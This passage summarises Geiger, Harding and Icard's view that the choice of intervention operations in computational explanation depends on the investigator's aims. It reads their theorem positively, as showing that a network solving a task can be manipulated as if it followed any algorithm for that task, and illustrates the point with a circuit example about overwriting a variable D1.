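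Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the choice of operations should depend on what we want from a theory of computational explanation, so the requirement comes from the investigator. They also suggest a more positive reading of the theorem. Researchers usually welcome results showing that any agent with certain abilities must have a corresponding internal structure, because they can then learn about an agent from its behaviour. Likewise, we could learn from the theorem that a network that solves a task can be manipulated as if it followed any algorithm for that task. They argue that questions about implementation are best pursued together with generalisation and prediction. In the circuit with D1 and D2, an engineer who wants to change the answer by overwriting only D1 would learn from one run that it doesn't work, whatever we call B1.
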